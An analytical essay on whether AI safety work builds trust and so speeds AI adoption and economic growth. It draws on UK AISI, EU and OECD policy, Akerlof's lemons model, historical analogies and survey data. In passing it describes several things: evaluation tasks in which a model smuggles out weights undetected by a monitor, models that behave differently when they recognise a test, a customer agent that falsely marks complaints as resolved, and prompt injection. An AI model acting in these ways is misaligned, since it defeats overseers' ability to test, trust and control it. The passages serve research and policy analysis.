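# The argument that AI safety makes adoption and growth possible

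## What the growth argument is and where it came from

The growth argument is the claim that work on AI safety leads people to trust AI, that people who trust it use it more, and that wider use makes the economy grow. Governments, AI companies and safety researchers have all made this argument, most often since 2023. It competes with the older and still common view that safety rules slow industry down.

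The UK government used the growth argument on 30 July 2025, when it announced a fund of over £15 million for research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Its press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, presents solving alignment as a way to remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", a lack of trust. In the same release, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, gives another reason for the fund, which is that misaligned and highly capable systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". Irving's reason doesn't depend on what people think of AI, whereas the reason about trust would hold even if no AI system ever became dangerous.

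### The terms, with one example

Suppose an energy supplier puts an AI agent on its customer-service line. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text, and this one can open account records, change tariffs and issue refunds.

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, including accidents, misuse and loss of human control. One such accident would be the agent misreading a payment history and sending a debt collector to a customer who owes nothing. AI security is protection against people who would misuse or attack the system. For example, a fraudster might hide instructions in a complaint to make the agent send him other customers' bank details, an attack called prompt injection.

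Experts disagree about where safety ends and security begins. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) divide the two by intent, so that safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. They also complain that engineers and policymakers use the words inconsistently. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define safety more broadly, calling a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". They keep "security" for resilience against technical interference, such as cyberattacks. The broad sense of safety suits the growth argument better, because a customer whose bank details have leaked loses trust in the agent whether or not a criminal caused the leak. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and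 has since used "security" as its label for work on the most serious AI risks generally.

Alignment can fail without an attack or a malfunction. If the developer rewarded the agent in training for closing complaints quickly, the agent may have learned to mark unresolved complaints as resolved, which the supplier never wanted.

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The supplier could send its agent ten thousand invented complaints, some with hidden instructions, and count the leaks. Assurance uses checks, audits and certificates to turn such results into evidence for a buyer or regulator that the system meets a stated standard. A supplier with no AI specialists will depend on assurance. Developers can also write a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, usually with supporting evidence,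 that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

Adoption is the use of AI by firms, public bodies and individuals. It varies in breadth (how many of them use AI) and depth (how much they let it do), and one can be high while the other is low. A yes-or-no survey measures only breadth, so a supplier whose agent only answers questions about opening hours counts the same as one whose agent issues refunds with no human check.

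The supplier almost certainly rents the model inside its agent rather than building it. The model may be a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and other people can rent it for other purposes. In 2025 several developers strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for Bengio and colleagues' report. Danger on this scale is called catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, very large damage or a lasting loss of human control. Wrong refunds and leaked bank details are far less serious. The supplier could be happy with its agent even while the catastrophic risk from the underlying model grew.

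### What a government AI institute does

Several governments now employ their own specialists to test frontier models. The UK founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and Canada, Japan and South Korea, among others, also have institutes. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, by its own account, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. AI companies give it access to leading models before release. Its staff test the models, report weaknesses to the companies, and tell ministers and allied governments what the models can do.

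The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes more than 80 automated evaluations that its staff have built for cyberattacks, the hardest of which require roughly the skill of a professional. Automated tests are quick but often miss the upper limit of a model's ability, so teams of hackers and AI specialists also test the model by hand. The agenda also describes 50 tasks that measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one of these, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while it carries out a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. One limit of such tests is that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behaviour to suit, as PR Newswire reported in its summary of Bengio and colleagues' findings.

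All this depends on voluntary agreement. No British statute requires developers to let AISI test their models, and AISI has no power to license models, order changes or stop a release. The companies' own safety commitments are also largely voluntary. CADE noted in *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such commitments into formal requirements.

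AISI needs companies to cooperate and ministers to take an interest, which may help explain how it introduces its work. Its research agenda begins with economic growth and public services, then turns to security risks that "must be addressed to build public trust and ensure safe adoption". The same document includes a programme on autonomous systems, meant to find out whether models could escape control measures or cause catastrophic harm.

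### Brussels and Paris, 2018 to 2020

The claim that trust increases uptake is older than any of these institutes. In December 2018 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission, published draft ethics guidelines for "Trustworthy AI made in Europe". The group argued that an ethical approach would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". It wanted ethics to inspire "a unique brand of AI" and said it did not mean to stifle innovation.

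The draft drew more than 500 comments. The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), appeared on 8 April and set three conditions for trustworthy AI: it must obey the law, respect ethical principles and be robust, both technically and in its social setting. The group turned these conditions into seven requirements, one of which was "technical robustness and safety". The others included privacy, fairness, transparency and human oversight.

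Six weeks later the idea had the backing of governments well beyond Europe. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which mostly wealthy countries coordinate economic policy, issued its *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The preamble calls the trustworthiness of AI systems "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI". The *Recommendation* also speaks of turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", so that makers of trustworthy systems could win customers from careless rivals. The G20 group of large economies endorsed the *Recommendation*'s principles that June.

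The fullest early version of the argument is the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Commission proposed an "ecosystem of excellence", made up of research funding, skills and investment, and an "ecosystem of trust", made up of regulation. The Commission wrote that trustworthiness was a prerequisite for the uptake of digital technology, and that a clear European framework would build trust among consumers and businesses and "therefore speed up the uptake of the technology".

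In that reasoning, rules would give citizens the confidence to use AI and give companies and public bodies the legal certainty to innovate with it. Legal certainty does not depend on public opinion, because a firm that knows what the law requires can invest even if its customers think no better of AI than before. The Commission worried about legal certainty too. Malta already had a voluntary certification scheme and Denmark had a prototype of a data ethics seal, and the Commission feared that a patchwork of national schemes would split the European market.

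In its white paper, the European Commission asserted that lack of trust was "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", along with a lack of investment and skills. This is the argument's central factual claim, but the Commission cited no survey or figure to support it.

The Commission was mainly concerned with dangers well short of catastrophe. It listed threats to fundamental rights, such as facial-analysis software that often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. It also listed unsafe products, such as a self-driving car that misidentifies an object and crashes, and the difficulty victims might have in winning compensation. It left out military uses and measures against the criminal misuse of AI, and did not include loss of human control over advanced systems among the main risks. Governments took up catastrophic risk in 2023, with the first AI safety summit and the founding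 of AISI. By then officials had been linking trust to uptake for about five years, and they had developed the idea with biased software and faulty products in mind.

### Why safety advocates took it up

Lin and colleagues trace AI safety to a different origin, in debates that became prominent in the mid-2000s about how to keep hypothetical machines far more capable than people controllable and beneficial. Advocates who came out of those debates asked governments to spend money preventing a harm that had not happened. If they succeeded it never would, so there would be nothing to show for the money. The burden, however, was immediate, because testing takes staff and delays products, and it fell on companies that a government seeking growth wants to attract. The growth argument let advocates tell such a government that safety was closer to an investment than a cost.

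GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, made an early version of the argument in its *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. It supported the Commission's "ecosystem of trust" for commercial reasons as well as to protect Europeans' safety and rights. It wrote that accidents and misuse "would risk undermining the trust necessary for this industry to flourish", and that trustworthy technology would help the European AI sector compete in the long run. It also conceded, as people who make this argument usually do, that a framework could stifle innovation if it was not proportionate and flexible.

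By 2026, the argument appeared in safety researchers' own statement of priorities, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were among the lead writers. In a note for policymakers, they and their colleagues state that "uncertainty about safety is itself holding back adoption". They write that concerns about reliability and security are leading bottlenecks for AI agents, so progress there is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". They justify other items on the same list without promising more adoption. For biological and chemical security, they cite the threat of weapons, including pandemic-scale threats. For loss of control, the concern is whether developers can still oversee systems that now automate much of their own safety work. The writers apply the growth argument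 to products like the energy supplier's agent, where a buyer can see what better safety would be worth, and they defend the work on catastrophic risk on its own merits.

When Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said in a press release that trust and confidence in AI were "crucial to unlocking its full potential". According to the same press release, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Casper and Mindermann put the growth in revenue from frontier models at over 400% in a year. Any distrust has not prevented one of the fastest expansions of any technology, but adoption might have been deeper, or quicker in hospitals and public offices, if people had trusted AI more.

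It remains to ask whether the argument is true, and if so, for which kinds of safety work. A second question is how it affected governments' attention to catastrophic risk. A ministry that funds safety for the sake of growth may fund research on loss of control that it would otherwise have refused. It may also come to think of safety as preventing whatever puts customers off.

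## The argument, premise by premise

In June 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, summarized the growth argument on a slide: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." NIST (2024), the American standards agency that housed her institute, published the slide. Two weeks later Kelly repeated the line at an Amazon Web Services conference. According to Washington Technology's *Balancing innovation and safety* (2024), she added that the institute did not intend to slow the use of generative AI.

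For Kelly's chain to end in economic growth, four things have to be true:

1. Distrust holds adoption back.
2. The distrust is about risks that safety work can reduce.
3. People can tell when the risk has fallen.
4. More adoption makes the economy grow.

The claim that distrust holds adoption back would be false if people who distrust AI used it anyway, or if non-users stayed away for other reasons. A dentist with one receptionist may have no use for the kind of customer-service agent an energy supplier uses, however safe it is. Surveys on this point are hard to interpret because people often come to trust a product by using it.

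The next premise would be false if most distrust came from fears about jobs and power. An opinion article in IPS Journal reports that Americans worry that AI will eliminate jobs, that governments will use it for surveillance and criminals for crime, and that powerful people will take most of the benefits. Safety work can make crime harder, but it does little about who gets the benefits, and it could make the worry about jobs worse. If the supplier's agent never misread a payment history, the supplier would have less reason to keep the staff who check the agent's work.

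The claim that people can tell when the risk has fallen would be false if safer and more dangerous systems looked the same to buyers, or if buyers didn't believe whoever told them the difference. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, and their work is discussed later in this section.

Finally, adoption would not bring growth if firms used AI without producing more. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots that tell users what they want to hear get higher satisfaction scores but give less reliable answers, so people could use AI more while benefiting less. A firm can also lose money by adopting an unreliable AI agent to handle its refunds.

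All four premises could be true and the effect could still be small. Suppose 40 of every 100 firms do not use AI, and distrust keeps half of those, or 20, away. Half of the 20 worry about something that safety work can fix, and half of the remaining 10 would hear of the improvement and believe it. Perfect safety work would then bring in five more firms. The real fractions are unknown, but they multiply in the same way.

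### Precondition, accelerator or protection against an accident

Politicians often make two or three different claims about safety and growth as if they were one. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, did this in the February 2025 speech in which he renamed AISI, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He promised new jobs and an end to slow growth, then said that "none of that is possible unless we can mitigate its risks". That makes safety a strict precondition, without which there is no adoption at all. Later he said that "the faster we can keep our nation safe", the faster people could embrace AI. That makes safety an accelerator, since people would adopt AI anyway but safety makes them adopt more of it or adopt it sooner.

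The claim that safety is a strict precondition for adoption is false in general. Kyle told the same audience that existing safeguards were not sufficient and that attackers could get round them on every model AISI had tested, yet hundreds of millions of people were using AI anyway. Safety can still be a precondition for particular uses, usually because a law or contract requires it. For example, a hospital may be unable to install an uncertified diagnostic tool even if its doctors want one.

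The accelerator claim is harder to refute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of it, arguing that credible audits by outsiders would "unlock" broader adoption because firms and public agencies could rely on a shared assessment instead of each examining a frontier model themselves. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite surveys by IBM and the consultancy Bain in which firms that invest in AI governance can adopt AI faster. Such firms may simply be better run, and both IBM and Bain sell services to companies adopting AI. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also concede that governance has a high upfront cost and can slow deployment. The accelerator claim would be false wherever safety work delayed products by more than the resulting trust sped them up.

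Another version of the argument concerns future accidents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), the steering committee behind the Singapore Consensus on safety research, warn that a few high-profile incidents anywhere in the world can create enough unease to deny everyone the benefits of a technology. Brundage and colleagues say the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how one accident can set back a whole industry, including its safer companies.

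This version requires only that a serious accident would turn people or governments against AI, and that safety work makes such an accident less likely. It can hold even if nobody distrusts AI today or notices the safety work while it is succeeding. Suppose an accident would cost the industry £100 billion in lost business, and safety work cuts its probability from 4% to 2%. The work is then worth £2 billion to the industry, even in a year when sales are booming. Fast adoption refutes the strict precondition and counts somewhat against the accelerator, but not against this version.

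The accident version is also the easiest to connect with catastrophic risk, although, oddly, it includes only the business lost after a disaster and not the deaths. It also has a practical weakness, which Brundage and colleagues illustrate with the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, when distrust spread from the guilty firms to others. They note that distrust can last for years after such a failure. A careful company can therefore pay for safety and still lose its customers because of a careless rival, so it has less reason to pay than the industry as a whole would have.

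### A buyer's trust, the public's and a government's

"Trust" is as vague in these speeches as "safety". *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a paper on AI standards and certification, claims that certification reassures buyers and investors, gives regulators confidence in oversight by accredited third parties, and lets the public trust that a system has met agreed thresholds. These groups want different things, so a certificate that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

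The manager who buys the energy supplier's agent wants to know how often it will issue wrong refunds and who will pay when it does. Brundage and colleagues add that courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying frontier AI, so a firm may be found negligent years later for a decision that seemed sensible at the time. An audit gives the firm evidence that it took care. Such evidence can raise adoption without raising trust, as can the legal certainty that the European Commission wanted.

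Members of the public who will never buy an AI product can still vote for restrictions or oppose the data centres for which AI companies need permits. IPS Journal argues that most of the public cannot assess claims about machine learning, and instead judge AI by whether they trust the institutions that develop, sell and regulate it. As evidence, it notes that people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden are more excited about AI than Americans are, and also trust their governments more. At least half in each of those countries say they trust the government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States. The comparison covers only a few countries, which also differ in income, age and much else, so it cannot establish that trust explains the difference in excitement.

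A government is both a regulator and a customer, and it may know things that nobody else does. Kyle said in Munich that AISI would test models from any country, and that ministers "can't discuss these results publicly" but would share them with allies. Secret results can give a minister the confidence to permit or buy a model, but they don't help a hospital manager choose between two models unless she trusts AISI enough to take its silence as a good sign.

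### Why good products can disappear when buyers cannot judge them

A branch of economics deals with the claim that people can tell when a risk has fallen. It began with *The Market for "Lemons"*, in which Akerlof (1970) asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. The owner of a used car learns over time whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but a buyer can't tell by looking, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

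Akerlof showed that this can stop all trade in a market. In his model, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which a buyer values at 3/2 × *p*/2, or three quarters of *p*. Buyers won't pay more than that, so no cars are sold at any price.

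The same reasoning applies to AI products. Suppose half the products on sale are safe and half are unsafe. A safe product is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 70. An unsafe one is worth 20 and costs 10. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer at most 60, the average of 100 and 20. Sellers of safe products would lose at least 10 on every sale, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only unsafe products remain, they offer no more than 20.

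Now suppose a seller can have a product tested for 10, and only safe products pass. A safe product now costs 80 and sells for up to 100, so sellers of safe products return to the market. Each sale of a safe product creates a gain of 20, split between buyer and seller according to the price. With 50 products of each kind, the total gain in the market rises from 500, all of it from unsafe products, to 1,500. The growth argument is most convincing here, because trade grows even though the test costs money. Unsafe products still sell, at 20 or less, to buyers who know they are unsafe.

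The result depends on how common unsafe products are. If at least five in eight products were safe, buyers would offer 70 or more for a product of unknown safety, and safe sellers would have stayed in the market. Those sellers might still pay for the test, because a certified product sells for more than an unknown one. But the test would then add no trade, and would only move money from unsafe sellers to safe ones, at a cost of 10 for each safe product. Testing therefore brings growth only if doubts about quality are keeping good products off the market.

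Papakonstantinou and colleagues believe that AI is, or soon will be, a market for lemons in Akerlof's sense, where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, because a company that pays for safety teams and a company that merely claims to care can use the same marketing language. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% thought their firm had expertise in the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. With so few respondents the percentages are rough, but they fit Akerlof's model, with investors who would pay for quality but can't recognize it.

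Safe companies could publish details of how their systems behave, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues think honesty would put them at too great a disadvantage. A company that documents its model's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, competitors and people who want to sue, risks that a silent company avoids. Buyers also have little reason to believe what a seller writes about itself. Akerlof described other remedies: guarantees, which make the seller bear the risk; brand names, which disappointed customers can punish; and licences, which show that someone has checked a doctor or a barber. Guarantees and brands work less well for rare disasters, because customers cannot punish a brand for a flaw that has not yet appeared, and a guarantee against a catastrophe is worth no more than the company's assets.

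That leaves testing by outsiders, which both Papakonstantinou and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues propose. Several of them work for organisations that promote certification or auditing, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits can go wrong, citing Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to expose huge frauds. Auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients have a reason not to look too closely. The paper sets out four levels of assurance for frontier AI companies, the top two of which are not yet technically feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

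An imperfect test can still keep safe sellers in the market. In the example above, suppose every unsafe seller also pays for the test and some of them pass. Safe sellers need a price of at least 80 to stay. If one in three unsafe products passes, the average certified product is worth exactly 80 to a buyer. If more than one in three passes, safe sellers leave again and the certificate is useless.

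That limit may be hard to meet for frontier models, because some can tell when they are being tested. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite the testing firm Apollo Research, which examined Anthropic's model Claude 4.6. The model often remarked that it was being evaluated, and Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that this problem is worst for the systems that most need scrutiny. So a certificate could be quite good evidence that the energy supplier's agent calculates refunds correctly, but poor evidence about loss of control.

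*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested Akerlof's idea on people choosing between AI systems. The 330 participants, recruited online, each faced 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label, though a third of the lemons also had a high accuracy score.

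The labels helped participants pick fewer lemons. When three or six of the ten systems were lemons, participants who saw labels also earned more than those who didn't. But they did not hand over significantly more decisions to AI. When nine of the ten systems were lemons, the labels didn't significantly raise earnings either, and participants without labels would have earned more by delegating far less often.

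Another group of 30 people received full information in the market with nine lemons, so they could identify the good system with certainty. They used AI more than people in that market who had no information, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that some participants may have overrated their own judgement, some may have wanted to stay in control, and some may still have distrusted the AI. A safety certificate would address only the distrust.

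The experiment left out an important part of Akerlof's model. Prices were fixed and the simulated sellers could not leave, so the labels could not bring good sellers back. The experiment does show that people can use information about quality to switch from one AI product to another without using more AI overall. Such switching would help a company with a safer product more than it would help a country seeking growth, though the country would gain something from the better decisions.

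### What happened with cars, aircraft, reactors and crops

People often support the growth argument with an analogy, and analogies influence policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* surveys 55 analogies for AI and gives cases where the choice of analogy affected internet and AI law. The analogies used for the growth argument have histories that can be checked.

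The most popular analogy is that brakes let a car go faster. At a conference in 2025, the AI governance strategist Luana Lo Piccolo compared AI with Formula One racing and warned that "without the brake, speed becomes recklessness", according to Techweek's *Why AI Needs More Than a Green Light*. Brakes do let a car go faster, since a driver who cannot stop has to drive very slowly. But unlike most buyers of AI models, a driver can feel that the brakes work each time she presses the pedal, without needing a certificate, and she is at risk herself if they fail.

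Car makers were much slower to supply protection that drivers couldn't feel working. The United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, or airbags in all of them until 1998, although engineers had shown in the 1950s that airbags could work. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) recounts that manufacturers argued at each stage that buyers would choose safety features if they wanted them, and that rules would raise costs and kill innovation. Deaths fell substantially after the rules changed. But Americans had taken to the car decades before 1968 because it was useful, even though it was far more dangerous then than it is now. Volvo used safety to sell its cars, which is evidence that safety can win customers for one manufacturer, but not that the whole market grew.

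The history of cars also offers an example for the other side. Howell recalls in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* that nineteenth-century rules in Europe and the United States required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each car. This kept cars to walking pace and removed their main advantage over horses. Seat belts, by contrast, save lives without slowing the car. A government therefore cannot tell from the comparison with brakes whether a proposed AI rule would work like a seat belt or like a red flag.

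Steam boilers are a closer analogy to AI, because a factory owner cannot see a weak seam. The flyingpenguin blog post *No Brakes, No Speed* uses them to argue for mandatory certification of AI agents, under the slogan "Inspection is Speed". It notes that hundreds of boilers exploded each year while makers certified their own. Inspection may well have made boilers safer and cheaper to run. But hundreds of explosions a year also mean that many owners were already using boilers without independent inspection.

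Aviation supports the accelerator claim best. Brundage and colleagues recount that leaders of the American aircraft industry campaigned for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification compulsory, because they believed aeroplanes could not reach their commercial potential unless the federal government improved safety. The government tightened its standards considerably after later accidents, including the collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The leaders' belief does not measure how much safety contributed to the industry's growth, and faster aircraft and cheaper fares also brought in passengers. But it is still some evidence, because companies rarely ask to be regulated and these had money at stake.

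In aviation, perceived safety stayed close to real safety. Crashes are public and easy to count, and the passengers who bear the risk are also the customers. Regulators could learn from each accident, and over decades the public could see accidents become rarer. Trust in institutions also mattered. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, which Brundage and colleagues blame on excessive self-certification and commercial pressure. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and passengers returned to it after regulators cleared it to fly again. There is no such record of catastrophic AI accidents to learn from, and a society might not get another chance after the first one.

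Nuclear power is the main example for the accident version of the argument, and it shows that a country's own safety record may not protect its industry. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was a Soviet design without the strong containment building that surrounds most Western reactors. Italians still voted against nuclear power in referendums the following year, and Italy closed its plants. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima plant in Japan. This did not make Germany's reactors any less safe, and no tsunami of that size threatened them. But according to IPS Journal, widespread public opposition after Fukushima led the German government to shut down all its nuclear plants. People saw nuclear power as less safe than before, and they had less confidence in the experts who had called such accidents almost impossible.

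An accident does not always have that effect. France kept most of its reactors running after both disasters. In the United States, Three Mile Island worsened a decline that had already begun. Utilities had been cancelling reactor orders for several years because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. A disaster seems to do most damage to a technology that many people already oppose, as in Germany, or that already looks like poor value. If AI is similar, British safety work could not by itself protect British companies from the effects of an accident in California or Shenzhen, which is a reason for governments to cooperate on safety.

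Genetically modified (GM) food is the hardest case for the growth argument. In a survey cited by IPS Journal, about 88% of American scientists considered it safe to eat. Among the American public, 37% agreed in 2014 and 27% in 2020. Question wording can affect such figures, so the fall may be smaller than it looks, but the gap between scientists and the public is too wide to explain that way. The safety work had succeeded in the scientists' judgement but hadn't convinced most of the public, so more laboratory studies of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped.

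IPS Journal's explanation is that people who can't judge the evidence judge the institutions instead. It gives vaccines as another example. The share of Americans who considered vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024, which the article attributes mainly to declining trust in institutions and information sources rather than to new scientific evidence. The article doesn't test this explanation, but events in Europe in 1996 fit it. That March, British ministers who had insisted for years that beef was safe announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in people. Later that year, GM soya reached European shops, and officials told shoppers that it was safe too.

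Distrust had different effects in Europe and the United States, however. In Europe, supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their own-brand products and governments delayed new crops. In the United States, public distrust did not stop adoption, because the farmers who bought the seed and the regulators who approved it were both satisfied. By 2014, farmers were planting GM varieties on about nine in ten acres of maize and soya, though barely a third of the public thought the food safe. Farmers trusted the seed because they could see what it did for their harvest. Most shoppers never had to decide whether to buy GM food, because the law did not yet require a label.

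Early GM crops also gave shoppers almost nothing. They saved farmers work and money, but shoppers who saw no benefit had no reason to accept even a tiny risk. People who use a chatbot do get something from it, which may be why so many use AI without trusting it much. Someone living next to a new data centre, or losing a job to the energy supplier's agent, is in much the same position as the European shopper of the 1990s.

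## Whether distrust holds AI adoption back

Many people use AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked about both in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. More than 48,000 people in 47 countries took part, starting in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. The other 54% were unwilling, so at least 20% of all respondents must use AI regularly without being willing to trust it, which is about three in ten regular users.

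Distrust may still have made those people use AI less, and it may have kept others from using it at all. But in the same study, about two thirds of employees admitted relying on AI output without checking it, and more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI. Those mistakes came from too much trust, so a campaign to raise trust for the sake of growth would presumably produce more of them unless the systems also became more accurate.

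### Polls about trust

*What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, reports the best-known British figure: 38% of adults named a lack of trust as a barrier to adoption, more than named any other barrier. Ipsos surveyed 3,727 people between 30 May and 4 June 2025. It chose them at random through postal invitations and supplied devices to those without internet access, which makes the sample better than most online polls' samples.

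Respondents named a lack of trust in AI *content*, which is narrower than the lack of trust in AI described in the paper's opening paragraphs. Gilbert and Zandermann link this answer to chatbots that make things up. Privacy concerns came second at 32% and ethical concerns third at 28%, while only 15% named cost and 3% a lack of access. None of these answers shows that respondents worried about a catastrophe.

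Ipsos also asked people what they saw as the barriers to using generative AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can name unreliable answers as a barrier, so the responses don't necessarily explain why people don't use it. Younger people named distrust of content more often than older people, although they were more likely to see AI as an opportunity. Among people over 55, the most common barrier was lack of interest.

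People who use AI think better of it. Of those who used it at work every week, 26% saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of those who had not used it in the past year. After adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics, Gilbert and Zandermann found that weekly users were still about 20% more likely to see AI as an opportunity. They describe trust and use as increasing each other, but warn against treating their results as evidence of cause and effect. The direction of the effect matters for what a government should fund. If trust leads to use, it should pay for whatever makes AI trustworthy, but if use leads to trust, it might do better to pay for training courses.

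The share of people who cite distrust in a poll depends on the other answers they can choose from. City AM's *Lack of trust in AI tempers Starmer's tech push* reports an American poll by Ipsos in which 31% of respondents gave distrust as their main reason for not using AI tools more. Another 29% had no need for the tools, 19% didn't see the benefits, 7% couldn't afford them and 4% lacked access. Distrust was the most common answer, but "no need" and "no benefit" are nearly the same reason. If Ipsos had offered them as one answer, distrust would have come a distant second to their combined 48%. The distrust option also covered doubts about whether the tools gave "accurate or useful results", so someone who found chatbots useless could have chosen it.

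The Federation of Small Businesses (FSB), a British lobby group, surveyed 904 owners in November 2025, according to National Technology News' *FSB says AI fears preventing small businesses from adding £42bn*. Since 2023, the share using AI had risen from 20% to 55%, and the share worried about its risks had risen from 73% to 92%. The most common worry was inaccurate answers (54%), followed by security and the misuse of intellectual property (39% each), according to Caterer Licensee's *Trust Gap Threatens £42bn AI Opportunity, FSB says*. Legal liability was a worry for 30%.

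So worry and use rose together. Perhaps owners began to worry because they had started using AI and seen its mistakes. But the FSB's figures can't rule out that use would have risen to 65% if owners had been less worried.

The £42 billion in those headlines is the FSB's estimate of what wider and deeper use of AI could add to the economy each year. The FSB started from the average adopter's own estimate that AI had raised revenue by 3%. It then assumed that half of the 45% of small firms without AI would adopt it, and that existing users would use it 50% more. Small and medium-sized firms have a combined annual turnover of £2.8 trillion, so these figures give about £19 billion from new users and £23 billion from existing ones.

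More than half of the £42 billion would therefore come from firms that already use AI despite their worries. The figure is a guess about the value of more AI use, and the FSB did not estimate how much of that extra use depends on removing distrust. The FSB also counted turnover, which is larger than the value a firm adds and which one firm can gain at another's expense.

The FSB's demands show what small firms want done about their worries. They include standard "model cards" that tell buyers where their data goes and who owns the output, rules on who pays when AI makes a mistake, and government support with certification. All of these could help a shopkeeper even if nobody had tested whether the underlying model might escape human control.

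### What firms say is stopping them

When government researchers ask firms what stops them from using AI, the most common answer is that they have no use for it. *AI Adoption Research*, a report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is based on telephone interviews at 3,500 UK firms with at least five employees, conducted between February and May 2025. AISI is part of DSIT. Only 16% of the firms used AI, and 80% neither used it nor planned to. Interviewers asked non-users which factors "prevent you from adopting AI in your organisation", and asked users what had prevented them in the past.

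The department reports that lack of need and lack of skills were the most common barriers, but that ethical concerns were the most significant. Interviewers asked how significant a barrier was only if a firm had named it, so the finding about ethics covers only the 22% of firms that named it. Multiplying the share of firms that named a barrier by the share of those firms that considered it significant gives a rough estimate for the whole sample.

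| Barrier | Firms that named it | Of those, share that called it significant | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| No tools for developing models | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Projects too complex | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

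Ethical concerns fall from first place to sixth. They also include concerns about things that safety work can't change. For example, one small construction firm could not see how AI would help it without putting one of its employees out of work.

Among firms with no plans to adopt AI, 81% had not identified a use for it. At face value, this limits what more trust could achieve by itself, because at most 19% of those firms had already identified a use. A defender of the growth argument could reply that distrust is part of the reason firms haven't found one. For example, a shop owner who thinks chatbots make things up is unlikely to look for a way to use them.

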